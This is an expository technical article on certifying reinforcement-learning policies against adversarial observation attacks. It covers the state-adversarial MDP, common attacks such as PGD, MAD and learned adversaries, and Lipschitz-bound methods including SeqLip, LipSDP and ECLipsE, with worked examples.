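# Lipschitz and linear-relaxation certificates for reinforcement-learning policies

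## Policies, observation attacks and what a certificate promises

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to act in an environment so as to increase its total reward, where each reward is a number it receives after an action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. As with image classifiers, a change to the network's input too small for a person to notice can completely alter its output. Sensor noise, a GPS error or a deliberate attacker can therefore make a well-trained agent act badly. A certificate is a proof that limits this effect for every input change up to a stated size. One way to obtain a certificate is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Another is linear relaxation, which encloses the network's output between two linear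 functions of the input over a given region.

### Policies, returns and values

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent acts according to a policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Experiments usually report the undiscounted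 sum of an episode's rewards.

Policy networks have two common kinds of output. When the actions are few and discrete, as in an Atari game, a network such as the deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. A changed observation then affects the agent's choice only if it changes which action has the highest value.

Some policies choose continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, typically trains the network to output the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent draws its action. A related algorithm, DDPG, trains a network that outputs the action itself, with no randomness. In both cases, almost any change to the observation moves the network's output a little, so it is more useful to ask how far it moves.

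### When the observation is wrong

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard model of observation attacks, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). It extends the ordinary MDP with a set B(s) for each true state s, containing the states that an adversary may show the agent instead. The adversary ν picks a state ν(s) from this set, and the agent draws its action from π(· | ν(s)), but the environment transitions from the true state s. In the paper's example, a car plans its route by GPS, and an error in the reading changes its plotted position but not its actual one.

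A partially observable MDP, the older model for imperfect sensors, does not fit this case because it fixes the probabilities of the observations in advance. Here they depend on what the adversary decides, as Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*.

For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest adversary satisfies a recursive equation:

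V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], with a drawn from π(· | ŝ) and s′ from p(· | s, a)

The false state ŝ affects only the action, while reward and transition depend on the true state s. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the true worst-case value, so a computer can work out the worst case in an environment with a few dozen states. With images or a hundred continuous sensor readings, it cannot enumerate the states, so certificates and attacks have to bound the worst case from opposite sides.

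A three-state example in the same paper shows how far the worst case can fall below ordinary performance. With γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 in every state. If the adversary may show any state in place of any other, that policy's value drops to 0, because the adversary can always show a state for which the policy's action is wrong in the true state. A policy that chooses its action by coin toss in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because false observations don't affect how it acts.

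The example also shows that a policy that is best from every starting state need not exist. A policy that always takes the first action is worth 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third, and no policy without memory can keep those two values and improve the third. Kaplowitz and colleagues returned to this example and proved that there is still no universally best policy even when the agent remembers all its past observations. Memory can still raise the reward, because the agent may detect patterns in the false observations. Certification does not require a universally best policy, because it bounds how badly one finished policy can perform.

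A policy can be vulnerable to observation attacks even without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) solved a small grid world exactly, using a table of values instead of a network. An adversary that could shift the observed position by a single cell repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. Making a network smooth removes one source of weakness, but a policy that depends on the agent's exact position is still vulnerable.

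### Budgets and norm balls

Without a restriction on B(s), the adversary could show any observation, so nearly all work sets B(s) to a ball around the true state, containing every observation within distance ε of s, where ε is the perturbation budget. The ball's shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so its ball is a box in which each coordinate can change by up to ε independently. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and its ball is round. Most research on observation attacks uses the ℓ∞ ball, according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025). *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) treats both norms, and Lipschitz bounds are often given in ℓ2, so converting between the two matters.

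If each of n coordinates changes by at most ε, the sum of the squared changes is at most nε², so the ℓ2 distance is at most ε√n. The corners of the ℓ∞ box reach this limit. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers ℓ∞ budgets up to r/√n.

In low dimensions, converting an ℓ∞ budget to an ℓ2 radius loosens the certificate only a little. The simulated robot Hopper has 11 observed quantities, so a common ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 becomes an ℓ2 radius of about 0.25. For a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, the conversion multiplies the budget by 84. A budget of one brightness level out of 255 becomes a radius of 0.33, and the ball of that radius also contains perturbations that change one pixel by 84 levels. A proof for the whole ball therefore covers many perturbations outside the original budget. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded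 Policy Networks*, note the same looseness in high dimensions.

A single ε also assumes that all coordinates share a scale. This is true of pixels, but a robot's observation may mix positions, angles and torques. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) therefore gives each coordinate its own limit, which can be zero for a quantity the agent knows exactly. Others normalize the observation, then apply one ε to every coordinate.

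The adversary's budget ε usually applies to each step separately. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) instead limits the norm of the whole sequence of perturbations. In the ℓ2 norm, perturbations of size ε at each of 1,000 steps have a total norm of about 32ε, so a certificate for a total of ε is much weaker than one for ε at every step.

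### How attacks choose a perturbation

An attack searches B(s) for a harmful point. Ideally, it would minimize the return of the whole episode. Barbara and colleagues explain that gradient descent can do this when the attacker knows the environment's dynamics and reward and can differentiate them. Otherwise, attackers commonly look for the perturbation that changes the policy's output most at each step separately, regardless of its effect on the reward. This search is closely tied to the Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move.

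*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a study of image classifiers, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard tool for such searches. The attacker computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into the ball if it falls outside, and repeats. For an ℓ∞ budget, the step uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Against a DQN, the loss measures how poorly the scores agree with the action the agent would take in the true state, so a successful attack gives another action the highest score.

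Zhang and colleagues introduced the maximal action difference (MAD) attack for continuous actions in their 2020 paper, which also proves that the loss of value is small if the action distribution barely changes. MAD searches for the observation whose action distribution differs most from that of the true observation, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For Gaussians with a fixed covariance, this means moving the mean as far as possible. The gradient is zero at the unperturbed state, so plain gradient steps from there would never move, and the attack therefore adds random noise to each step.

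Unlike MAD, the Robust Sarsa (RS) attack from the same paper takes account of whether the changed action is a bad one. The attacker runs the frozen policy and uses Sarsa, a standard method, to fit a new estimate of Q to the observed rewards. A penalty keeps the estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because otherwise its gradients would guide the search poorly. The attacker then uses gradients to search B(s) for the observation whose resulting action has the lowest estimated Q in the true state. Earlier attacks of this type used the Q-network left over from training, but they failed when that network was poor, and PPO training normally doesn't produce one.

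All three attacks perturb one step at a time. MAD and PGD don't account for future steps. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how such an attacker only spoils the current best action, while one that plans can lead the agent step by step into a trap. An attacker can learn to plan with reinforcement learning. With the policy frozen, the agent and environment together form a new MDP in which the adversary's action is the perturbation and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The best policy in that MDP is the strongest adversary. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on this problem without using gradients from the agent. They put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the result, since a trained network only approximates the best solution.

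For image inputs the new MDP is enormous, because each of the adversary's actions is a whole image. Sun and colleagues reduce it by splitting the attack into two steps. A learned "director" chooses which way to push the agent's action probabilities, and an "actor" with access to the policy network computes a perturbation that pushes them that way.

### The certificate, the worst case and the attack

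*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of certificate. The first guarantees that a single action stays the same under every perturbation up to some size. The second gives a lower bound on the return that holds against any adversary within the perturbation budget. For continuous actions, the counterpart of the first is an upper bound on how far the action can move.

Neither kind of certificate guarantees that the policy is good. The coin-tossing agent has a perfect certificate of the first kind, because its action probabilities never change, but it loses half the reward.

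For the return, everything rests on one ordering:

certified return ≤ true worst-case return ≤ attacked return

The true worst case is the lowest expected return that any adversary within the budget can cause. Any particular attack is one of those adversaries, so the expected return under it is at least the true worst case, while a valid lower bound is at most the true worst case. This ordering requires the attack and the bound to use the same policy, norm, budget and starting conditions. Experiments estimate the expected return by averaging over perhaps 50 episodes, so sampling error can hide the order when the two values are close. For sensitivity, the order is reversed. The largest ratio of output change to perturbation size found by search is at most the true Lipschitz constant, which is at most the proven bound.

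A failed attack therefore proves nothing about the worst case. Mądry and colleagues conceded that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, it reached nearly the same loss each time. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not do much better, but they add that it does not rule out an isolated, much worse point. In reinforcement learning, a weak attack can make an agent look far more robust than it is. On one Hopper agent trained for robustness, an older attack did no harm, while the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues cut the reward from 3,705 to 1,076.

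A policy that fails certification may still be safe. Computing exact output limits is feasible only for small networks, so the proof uses a larger region that contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. Everett and colleagues compute a lower limit on each action's score this way, and it can be well below the true minimum. In the 2020 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, one Pong agent kept a perfect score under PGD although the method certified none of its actions. These two results alone don't show whether a stronger attack would beat the agent.

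Where a certificate holds, no later attack can overturn it. Researchers had repeatedly proposed defences that better attacks then defeated, and Wu and colleagues offer certification as a way to end that cycle.

### Outside the guarantee

An observation certificate assumes that the environment behaves as before. If a robot becomes heavier, the floor becomes more slippery, or an opponent moves real objects, the true transitions change. The theory of robust MDPs handles such changes by considering the worst case over transition probabilities. Interference between the agent's decision and its execution requires a separate model. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) studies an adversary that adds a bounded perturbation to the action after the policy has chosen it, so proving that the chosen action stays the same does not protect against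 this adversary.

A certificate also doesn't protect against tampering during training. An attacker who alters the rewards can teach the agent a behaviour the attacker has chosen. Because the proof depends only on the finished weights, it could equally well establish that the agent will carry out the planted behaviour reliably under noise.

Finally, the guarantee covers only perturbations inside the ball. An image shifted sideways by a few pixels looks almost the same to a person but can lie far outside a small ℓ∞ budget, because many pixels change by a lot. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that recent defences blunt budget-limited attacks even when ε is large, which gives attackers a reason to look outside the ball. Its own attack generates perturbations with the help of a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.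 ε is an input to the certificate, and whether its value is realistic depends on the sensor and the attacker.

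## Bounding sensitivity from the weights

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size ε cannot change its output by more than Lε. Computing L exactly is infeasible for most networks, so certificates rely on upper bounds. The bounds that require the least computation use only the network's weights.

An upper bound on L can be correct but too loose to be useful. The simulated robot Hopper takes three torques, each between −1 and 1, so any two of its actions are at most about 3.5 apart in the ℓ2 norm. At the ℓ2 radius of about 0.25 worked out earlier, any bound on L above 14 is vacuous, because it guarantees no more than the torque limits already do.

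### One layer at a time

A feedforward network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. When two inputs x and y pass through the layer, the bias cancels from the difference:

(Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y)

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer with weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. In the ℓ2 norm, this is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest singular value of W. The constant is easier to compute in the ℓ∞ norm, where it is the largest sum of absolute entries in any row. In the ℓ1 norm, it is the largest such sum in any column.

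The activation function then acts on each number separately. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 0 or 1, so it never moves two numbers further apart, which makes it 1-Lipschitz. Tanh, another common choice in policy networks, is also 1-Lipschitz. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the constants of other activations. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so counting it as 1 multiplies the bound by an unnecessary factor of four at every sigmoid layer. GELU and Swish have constants of about 1.13 and 1.1, which a valid bound has to include.

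If one layer stretches differences by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. Applying this to a whole network with K weight matrices and 1-Lipschitz activations gives the layer-wise bound, also known as the product bound:

L ≤ ‖W_K‖₂ × … × ‖W₂‖₂ × ‖W₁‖₂

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) traces this bound to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues on the sensitivity of image classifiers, and extends it to any automatically differentiable function.

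A residual block computes x + φ(x), so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of φ. Self-attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Any bound for a policy that contains self-attention must therefore be restricted to a limited set of observations.

### Computing the spectral norm

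Power iteration is the usual way to compute a spectral norm. It starts with a random vector v, then repeatedly multiplies v by W and then by Wᵀ, rescaling the result to length 1 each time. Each round enlarges the part of v that lies along the direction W stretches most, relative to the rest of v. After enough rounds, v points almost entirely in that direction, and the length of Wv is close to ‖W‖₂. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are nearly equal.

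The matrix W of a convolutional layer is too large to write down, so Scaman and Virmaux use automatic differentiation instead. If f is the layer, the gradient of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖² with respect to v is WᵀWv, the only product that power iteration needs.

Power iteration approaches ‖W‖₂ from below, because no vector of length 1 stretches by more than ‖W‖₂. If it stops early, the estimate is too small. This hardly matters when the norm is only a penalty during training, but a certificate can't rely on a product of such estimates, because the product is not a proven upper bound. Small policy networks can use a full singular value decomposition instead, which takes on the order of n³ operations for an n × n matrix, or a few hundred thousand for a layer with 64 units. For large convolutions, Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point to more advanced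 methods such as Gram iteration.

### A block that computes the absolute value

A very small network shows how loose the product bound can be. It has one input, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has slope 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Its weight matrices are the column W₁ = (1, −1)ᵀ and the row W₂ = (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is √2 × √2 = 2.

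A change of 1 in x changes the inputs of the hidden units by (1, −1), a vector of length √2. W₂ adds the two components, so it has its largest effect on vectors along (1, 1) and maps (1, −1) to 0. But only one ReLU is active at a time, so the change that reaches W₂ is either (1, 0) or (0, −1), and the output changes by 1. For the output to change by 2, the activation would have to turn (1, −1) into (1, 1), which requires a slope of −1.

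Some 1-Lipschitz activations have a slope of −1 at some inputs. With the absolute value in place of ReLU, the same weights would compute |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 2. The product bound is therefore the best possible for these weights if we know only that the activation is 1-Lipschitz. A better bound has to use the fact that ReLU's slope is never negative.

Stacking the blocks makes the product bound looser. Taking the absolute value twice gives the same result as taking it once, so a chain of L blocks still computes |x| and has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. The product bound is 2^L, which is 1,024 for ten blocks.

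The product bound is loose because it assumes that the worst direction of each layer lines up with the worst direction of the next, which rarely happens in ordinary networks. An n × n weight matrix with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/n preserves the squared length of a vector on average, but its spectral norm is close to 2 when n is large. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Zhou and Schoellig, 2019) uses this kind of random-matrix result to show that the expected product bound grows exponentially with depth once the weights are large enough. With the variance above, the bound roughly doubles at every layer, as it does for the chain of absolute values.

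### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Near a typical input, a network with one hidden layer has the slope matrix W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of W₂DW₁ over every D that some input produces. The absolute-value block has only two linear regions, but a layer of n units can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns.

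Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. They started from the known NP-hard problem of choosing, for given vectors h₁, …, hₙ, a vector σ with entries between 0 and 1 that maximizes the sum of the squares (hᵢ · σ)². They then built a network whose first weight matrix has the vectors hᵢ as its columns and whose output is the sum of its hidden units. When the slopes of the hidden units are the entries of σ, the network's gradient has entries hᵢ · σ, and its squared length is the sum to be maximized.

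The sum is convex in σ, so it reaches its maximum at a point where every entry is 0 or 1, and ReLU units can produce those values. Because the vectors hᵢ span the space of hidden units, some input produces each pattern of 0s and 1s. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing Lipschitz constants would therefore solve the original problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as networks grow, so exact answers may still be feasible for small ones. LipMIP, which Luo and colleagues describe, uses integer programming to find the exact ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant of a ReLU network over a bounded region. For larger networks, the practical approach is to allow every combination of slopes between 0 and 1, including combinations that no input produces. Maximizing over this larger set gives an upper bound. Exact maximization for a policy with two hidden layers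 of 64 units could still require checking 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) patterns, so the methods below simplify the problem in different ways.

### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, measures how well the weight matrices on either side of each activation layer can align. A singular value decomposition splits each weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. SeqLip divides the stretch of each inner matrix equally between the two neighbouring activation layers by taking its square root. For each activation layer, it then finds the slopes between 0 and 1 that maximize the norm of the matrix product across that layer, and it multiplies these maximum norms together.

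In the absolute-value block, W₁ sends every change along (1, −1)/√2, while W₂ responds most strongly to (1, 1)/√2. If the two ReLUs have slopes σ₁ and σ₂, the overlap between these directions is (σ₁ − σ₂)/2. Multiplying by the two spectral norms gives σ₁ − σ₂, whose absolute value is at most 1, so SeqLip returns the true constant, 1. It also returns 1 for a chain of any length, because each inner matrix stretches in only one direction and splitting it doesn't loosen the bound.

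In the most favourable theoretical case, each layer has one dominant singular value and the dominant directions of neighbouring layers are random. Activation slopes between 0 and 1 can then align these directions by at most about 1/π, so SeqLip lowers the product bound by a factor of about π at every activation layer. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers between them, which lowers the bound by a factor of about 100. The gain is smaller for trained networks because their weights are less favourable.

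Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 units per hidden layer on a function of two variables. With only two inputs, they could search a fine grid for the steepest point and come close to the true Lipschitz constant. The tightness ratio is the largest sensitivity found by search divided by the proven upper bound, and it is 1 for an exact bound.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Tightness ratio, product | Tightness ratio, SeqLip |
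|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 0.053 | 0.097 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 0.022 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 0.0009 | 0.007 |

For the ten-layer network, SeqLip's bound is almost eight times tighter than the product bound but still about 140 times the value found on the grid. Multiplying Frobenius norms, which are easier to compute and which some pruning methods use, gives a bound of more than 7 million for the same network.

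The exact version of SeqLip tries every on–off pattern in a layer, which limits it to layers of about 20 units. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use Greedy SeqLip, which searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. In very large layers, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values. If the ascent misses the maximum, the result falls below the SeqLip bound and may not be a valid upper bound. The error was at most 1% wherever they could check it, but this doesn't guarantee a valid bound in other cases. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, Greedy SeqLip reduced the estimate from 36 million to 5.5 million, which is still far too large for a useful certificate.

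### Multiplying weights before taking norms

Another approach rewrites the slopes. Any number d between 0 and 1 equals (1 + z)/2 for some z between −1 and 1. Making this substitution in the absolute-value block splits its slope into two parts:

W₂DW₁ = ½W₂W₁ + ½W₂ZW₁

The first part contains no unknown slopes, so we can multiply the matrices before taking a norm. Here W₂W₁ = 1 − 1 = 0. The second part is at most half the product of the spectral norms, or ½ × 2 = 1. The total bound is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

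Combettes and Pesquet derived the general form of this bound. In a network with ℓ hidden layers, the substitution produces 2^ℓ terms, each with Z between the weight matrices at a different subset of the layers. Where there is no Z, neighbouring matrices multiply directly, so positive and negative weights can cancel. The bound is the sum of the norms of all the terms, divided by 2^ℓ. In the chain of absolute values, every term with a direct multiplication is zero. The one remaining term contributes 2^L divided by 2^L, so the bound is 1 at any depth. The computation is modest for a policy with two or three hidden layers, which has four or eight terms, but 30 hidden layers would produce more than a billion.

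Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this bound is never worse than the product bound. They also introduced an alternative for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms that needs much less computation. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, multiplies the matrices together, and then takes a single norm. Each entry of the resulting matrix is the sum, over all paths from one input to one output, of the product of the absolute weights along the path.

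In those two norms, the absolute-matrix bound also never exceeds the product bound. It can exceed it in the ℓ2 norm, because taking the absolute values of a matrix's entries can raise its spectral norm. This matters little for observation attacks, because most use the ℓ∞ norm, and a bound computed in that norm needs no conversion to ℓ2.

Taking absolute values does not improve the bound for the example, because it removes the minus sign that makes the true constant small. The block has two paths of weight 1, so the bound is 2 for one block and 2^L for a chain of L blocks. Pintore and Després therefore combined the two ideas by expanding the slopes as Combettes and Pesquet do, multiplying neighbouring matrices with their signs intact, and only then taking absolute values. The combined bound is at least as tight as either of the others in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, and for the chain it is again exactly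 1.

One comparison of the bounds used 1,000 random networks with eight inputs, hidden layers of ten and six units, and three outputs, which are small enough to check every slope pattern. In the ℓ∞ norm, the maximum over all patterns averaged 14% of the product bound. The combined bound came closest to that maximum but was still about twice as large, at 29% of the product bound. SeqLip averaged 33%, the Combettes–Pesquet bound 45% and the absolute-matrix bound 55%.

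A second test shows that two networks computing the same function can receive very different certificates, depending on their weights. Pintore and Després built deep ReLU networks that approximate x² between 0 and 1, where the true Lipschitz constant is just under 2. At the largest depth they tabulated, the combined bound was exact, while the product bound was 2,049, the Combettes–Pesquet bound 66, SeqLip 49 and the absolute-matrix bound 7. When they computed the same function with different weights, the combined bound was no longer exact and grew steadily with depth, while all the others grew exponentially.

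### LipSDP

LipSDP, introduced by Fazlyab and colleagues in 2019, writes the slope condition of every hidden unit as an inequality and searches for the tightest bound that follows from a weighted sum of those inequalities. The absolute-value block is small enough to work through by hand.

Let Δ be the change in x, a the resulting change in relu(x), and b the change in relu(−x). Because ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, a lies between 0 and Δ, and b lies between 0 and −Δ. We can write both facts as products that are never negative:

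a(Δ − a) ≥ 0 and b(−Δ − b) ≥ 0

The output changes by a + b. Expanding the squares confirms the following identity:

Δ² − (a + b)² = (Δ − a + b)² + 2a(Δ − a) + 2b(−Δ − b)

Every term on the right-hand side is nonnegative, so (a + b)² ≤ Δ². The output therefore never changes by more than the input does, which gives a Lipschitz bound of 1.

LipSDP finds such proofs automatically. It assigns a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to each hidden unit and collects the multipliers in a diagonal matrix Λ. In the form that Syed and Hu give, the condition for a network with one hidden layer is

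```
[   I      −W₁ᵀΛ     0   ]
[ −ΛW₁      2Λ     −W₂ᵀ  ]   ⪰ 0
[   0      −W₂      γI   ]
```

Here ⪰ 0 means the matrix is positive semidefinite, so multiplying it on both sides by the same vector always gives a number that is at least zero. If some choice of multipliers satisfies the condition, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most √γ. Minimizing γ is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. Each additional hidden layer adds another block of rows and columns to the matrix.

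For the absolute-value block, the condition is

```
[  1    −λ₁    λ₂     0 ]
[ −λ₁   2λ₁    0     −1 ]   ⪰ 0
[  λ₂    0    2λ₂    −1 ]
[  0    −1    −1      γ ]
```

Set λ₁ = λ₂ = γ = 1. Multiplying the matrix by the vector (x, y₁, y₂, z) on both sides gives

(x − y₁ + y₂)² + (z − y₁ − y₂)²

This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, the condition holds, and the bound is √1 = 1. A valid bound can't be smaller than the true constant, which is also 1, so LipSDP returns exactly 1. The same multipliers work for a chain of any length, because adding the inequalities for all the blocks cancels every intermediate change.

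Syed and Hu point out that the product bound is one solution of the LipSDP condition, with multipliers computed from the spectral norms alone. In the block, those multipliers are λ₁ = λ₂ = ½, and γ = 4. LipSDP's bound is therefore never worse than the product bound, and the improvement comes from choosing better multipliers.

LipSDP can still overestimate a Lipschitz constant by a factor of two. The block relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two hidden units never both have slope 1, because their inputs have opposite signs. But LipSDP's slope conditions treat each unit separately, so they allow both slopes to be 1, in which case the block would compute x − (−x) = 2x. No bound based on those conditions alone can therefore be below 2.

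| Method | Absolute value, one block | Absolute value, ten blocks | relu(x) − relu(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product bound | 2 | 1,024 | 2 |
| Absolute matrices | 2 | 1,024 | 2 |
| SeqLip | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Combettes–Pesquet | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LipSDP | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Zhou and Schoellig use the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices, W_K…W₁, as a lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. This norm is the Lipschitz constant of the network with its activations removed. For the sign-flipped block it equals 2, twice the true value, so it isn't a lower bound for ReLU networks in general.

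None of the bounds in the table uses the biases, although biases help determine which units can be active together. Using the biases requires some knowledge of the inputs.

### Larger networks

The LipSDP matrix has a row for every input, hidden unit and output. A Hopper policy with 11 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and three outputs needs a matrix with 142 rows, which is small for a modern solver. A network that processes images has thousands of inputs and often many more hidden units. Solving time grows polynomially with problem size, but steeply enough to make LipSDP impractical for large networks.

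Luo and colleagues conclude that every method involves a tradeoff between computation and tightness. Power iteration takes little computation but gives loose bounds for deep networks, while semidefinite and integer programs give much stronger guarantees but take far more computation. Recent work tries to keep most of LipSDP's accuracy without solving one large program.

A 2024 method called ECLipsE splits the large matrix condition into a sequence of small ones, so that the cost grows only linearly with depth. It moves through the network one layer at a time and carries along a matrix M that summarizes the layers so far. M starts as the identity. At each hidden layer the method chooses multipliers Λ and updates M to

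2Λ − ΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛ

After the last hidden layer, the bound is the square root of the largest singular value of WM⁻¹Wᵀ, where W is the final weight matrix. The faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, gives all the units in a layer the same multiplier and computes that multiplier from a formula, so it needs no solver. Syed and Hu describe its bound as consistently tighter than the product bound in earlier experiments, for a similar amount of computation.

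For the absolute-value block, the formula gives λ = ½ and a bound of √2, between the product bound of 2 and the true value of 1. The error still multiplies when blocks are chained, but more slowly. Ten blocks give a bound of 32 instead of 1,024.

Syed and Hu found that the formula often doesn't give the best multiplier. ECLipsE-Fast sets each multiplier without using later weights, although the final bound depends on them. Their simplest change scales the multiplier by a constant c between 0 and 2, where c = 1 is the original method. For a single absolute-value block, the bound becomes √(2/c), which is 1.24 for c = 1.3 and approaches the exact value of 1 as c approaches 2.

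They also derived formulas that give each unit its own multiplier. One uses sums of absolute matrix entries instead of singular values, which makes it faster than ECLipsE-Fast. Every formula gives a valid upper bound, so they propose computing all the bounds and keeping the smallest.

The new formulas lowered the bounds only slightly on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The best one lowered the bound from 18.79 to 17.32 with 100 units per layer, and from 19.92 to 18.92 with 400. For a random network of 100 layers, the bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64. No formula was best on every network. The one based on absolute sums was best for the deep random networks but did worse than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four digit networks. Setting c = 1.3 lowered the bounds on the digit networks but raised them on the random ones.

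These experiments compare upper bounds only with each other. Without LipSDP values or a lower estimate for the same networks, we can't tell how loose the bound still is after it falls from 18.79 to 17.32.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) restricts the inputs to a ball around a given point. Within a small ball, some ReLUs are always active and have slope 1, while others are always inactive and have slope 0. The method computes the range of possible slopes for each unit, layer by layer, and uses these narrower ranges in place of the general range of 0 to 1. It also accepts activations whose slopes fall outside 0 to 1. Computation time still grows linearly with depth, and one variant needs no solver.

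The sign-flipped block lacked this extra information. If x is always positive in the region, the first ReLU has slope 1, the second has slope 0, and the bound falls from 2 to the correct value of 1. If the region contains 0, both units can still switch and the bound stays at 2. Xu and Sivaranjani found in experiments that the local bound approaches the network's actual sensitivity at the centre of the ball as the ball shrinks.

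The disadvantage of a local bound for a policy is that it applies to only one region. An agent sees a new observation at every step, each with its own ball of possible perturbations, so the bound must be recomputed throughout the episode. A global bound needs to be computed only once, after training. Designers can also build a small global bound into the policy, for instance by giving every layer a norm of 1.

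### Lower estimates from sampled gradients

Another way to measure sensitivity is to compute the network's gradient at many points and take the largest norm. For a network with several outputs, the gradient is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, and the norm is the spectral norm. The Lipschitz constant is the largest such norm over all possible inputs. A finite sample covers only some of those inputs, so its maximum can't exceed the constant and may be well below it.

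A single steep section is enough to defeat sampling. The function

1000 relu(x) − 1000 relu(x − 0.001)

is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 between 0 and 0.001, and then stays at 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. If we sample 1,000 points at random between −1 and 1, there is about a 60% chance that none of them lands on the steep section. Every gradient in the sample is then 0. An attacker who can shift an input near 0 by just 0.001 can nevertheless change the output from 0 to 1.

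Active search can still underestimate sensitivity. Scaman and Virmaux note that gradient ascent on the gradient norm fails for ReLU networks, because the norm is constant within each linear region and gives no direction to follow. On their ten-layer network with two inputs, simulated annealing, a randomized search, found a sensitivity of 5.8, compared with 10.0 at the data points and 17.1 from the grid search. A grid search is impossible when the inputs are a hundred sensor readings or thousands of pixels.

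CLEVER, another method in the review by Luo and colleagues, samples gradients around an input and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the largest gradient norm in that region, including at points it did not sample. The estimate is often realistic, but it is not a guaranteed bound.

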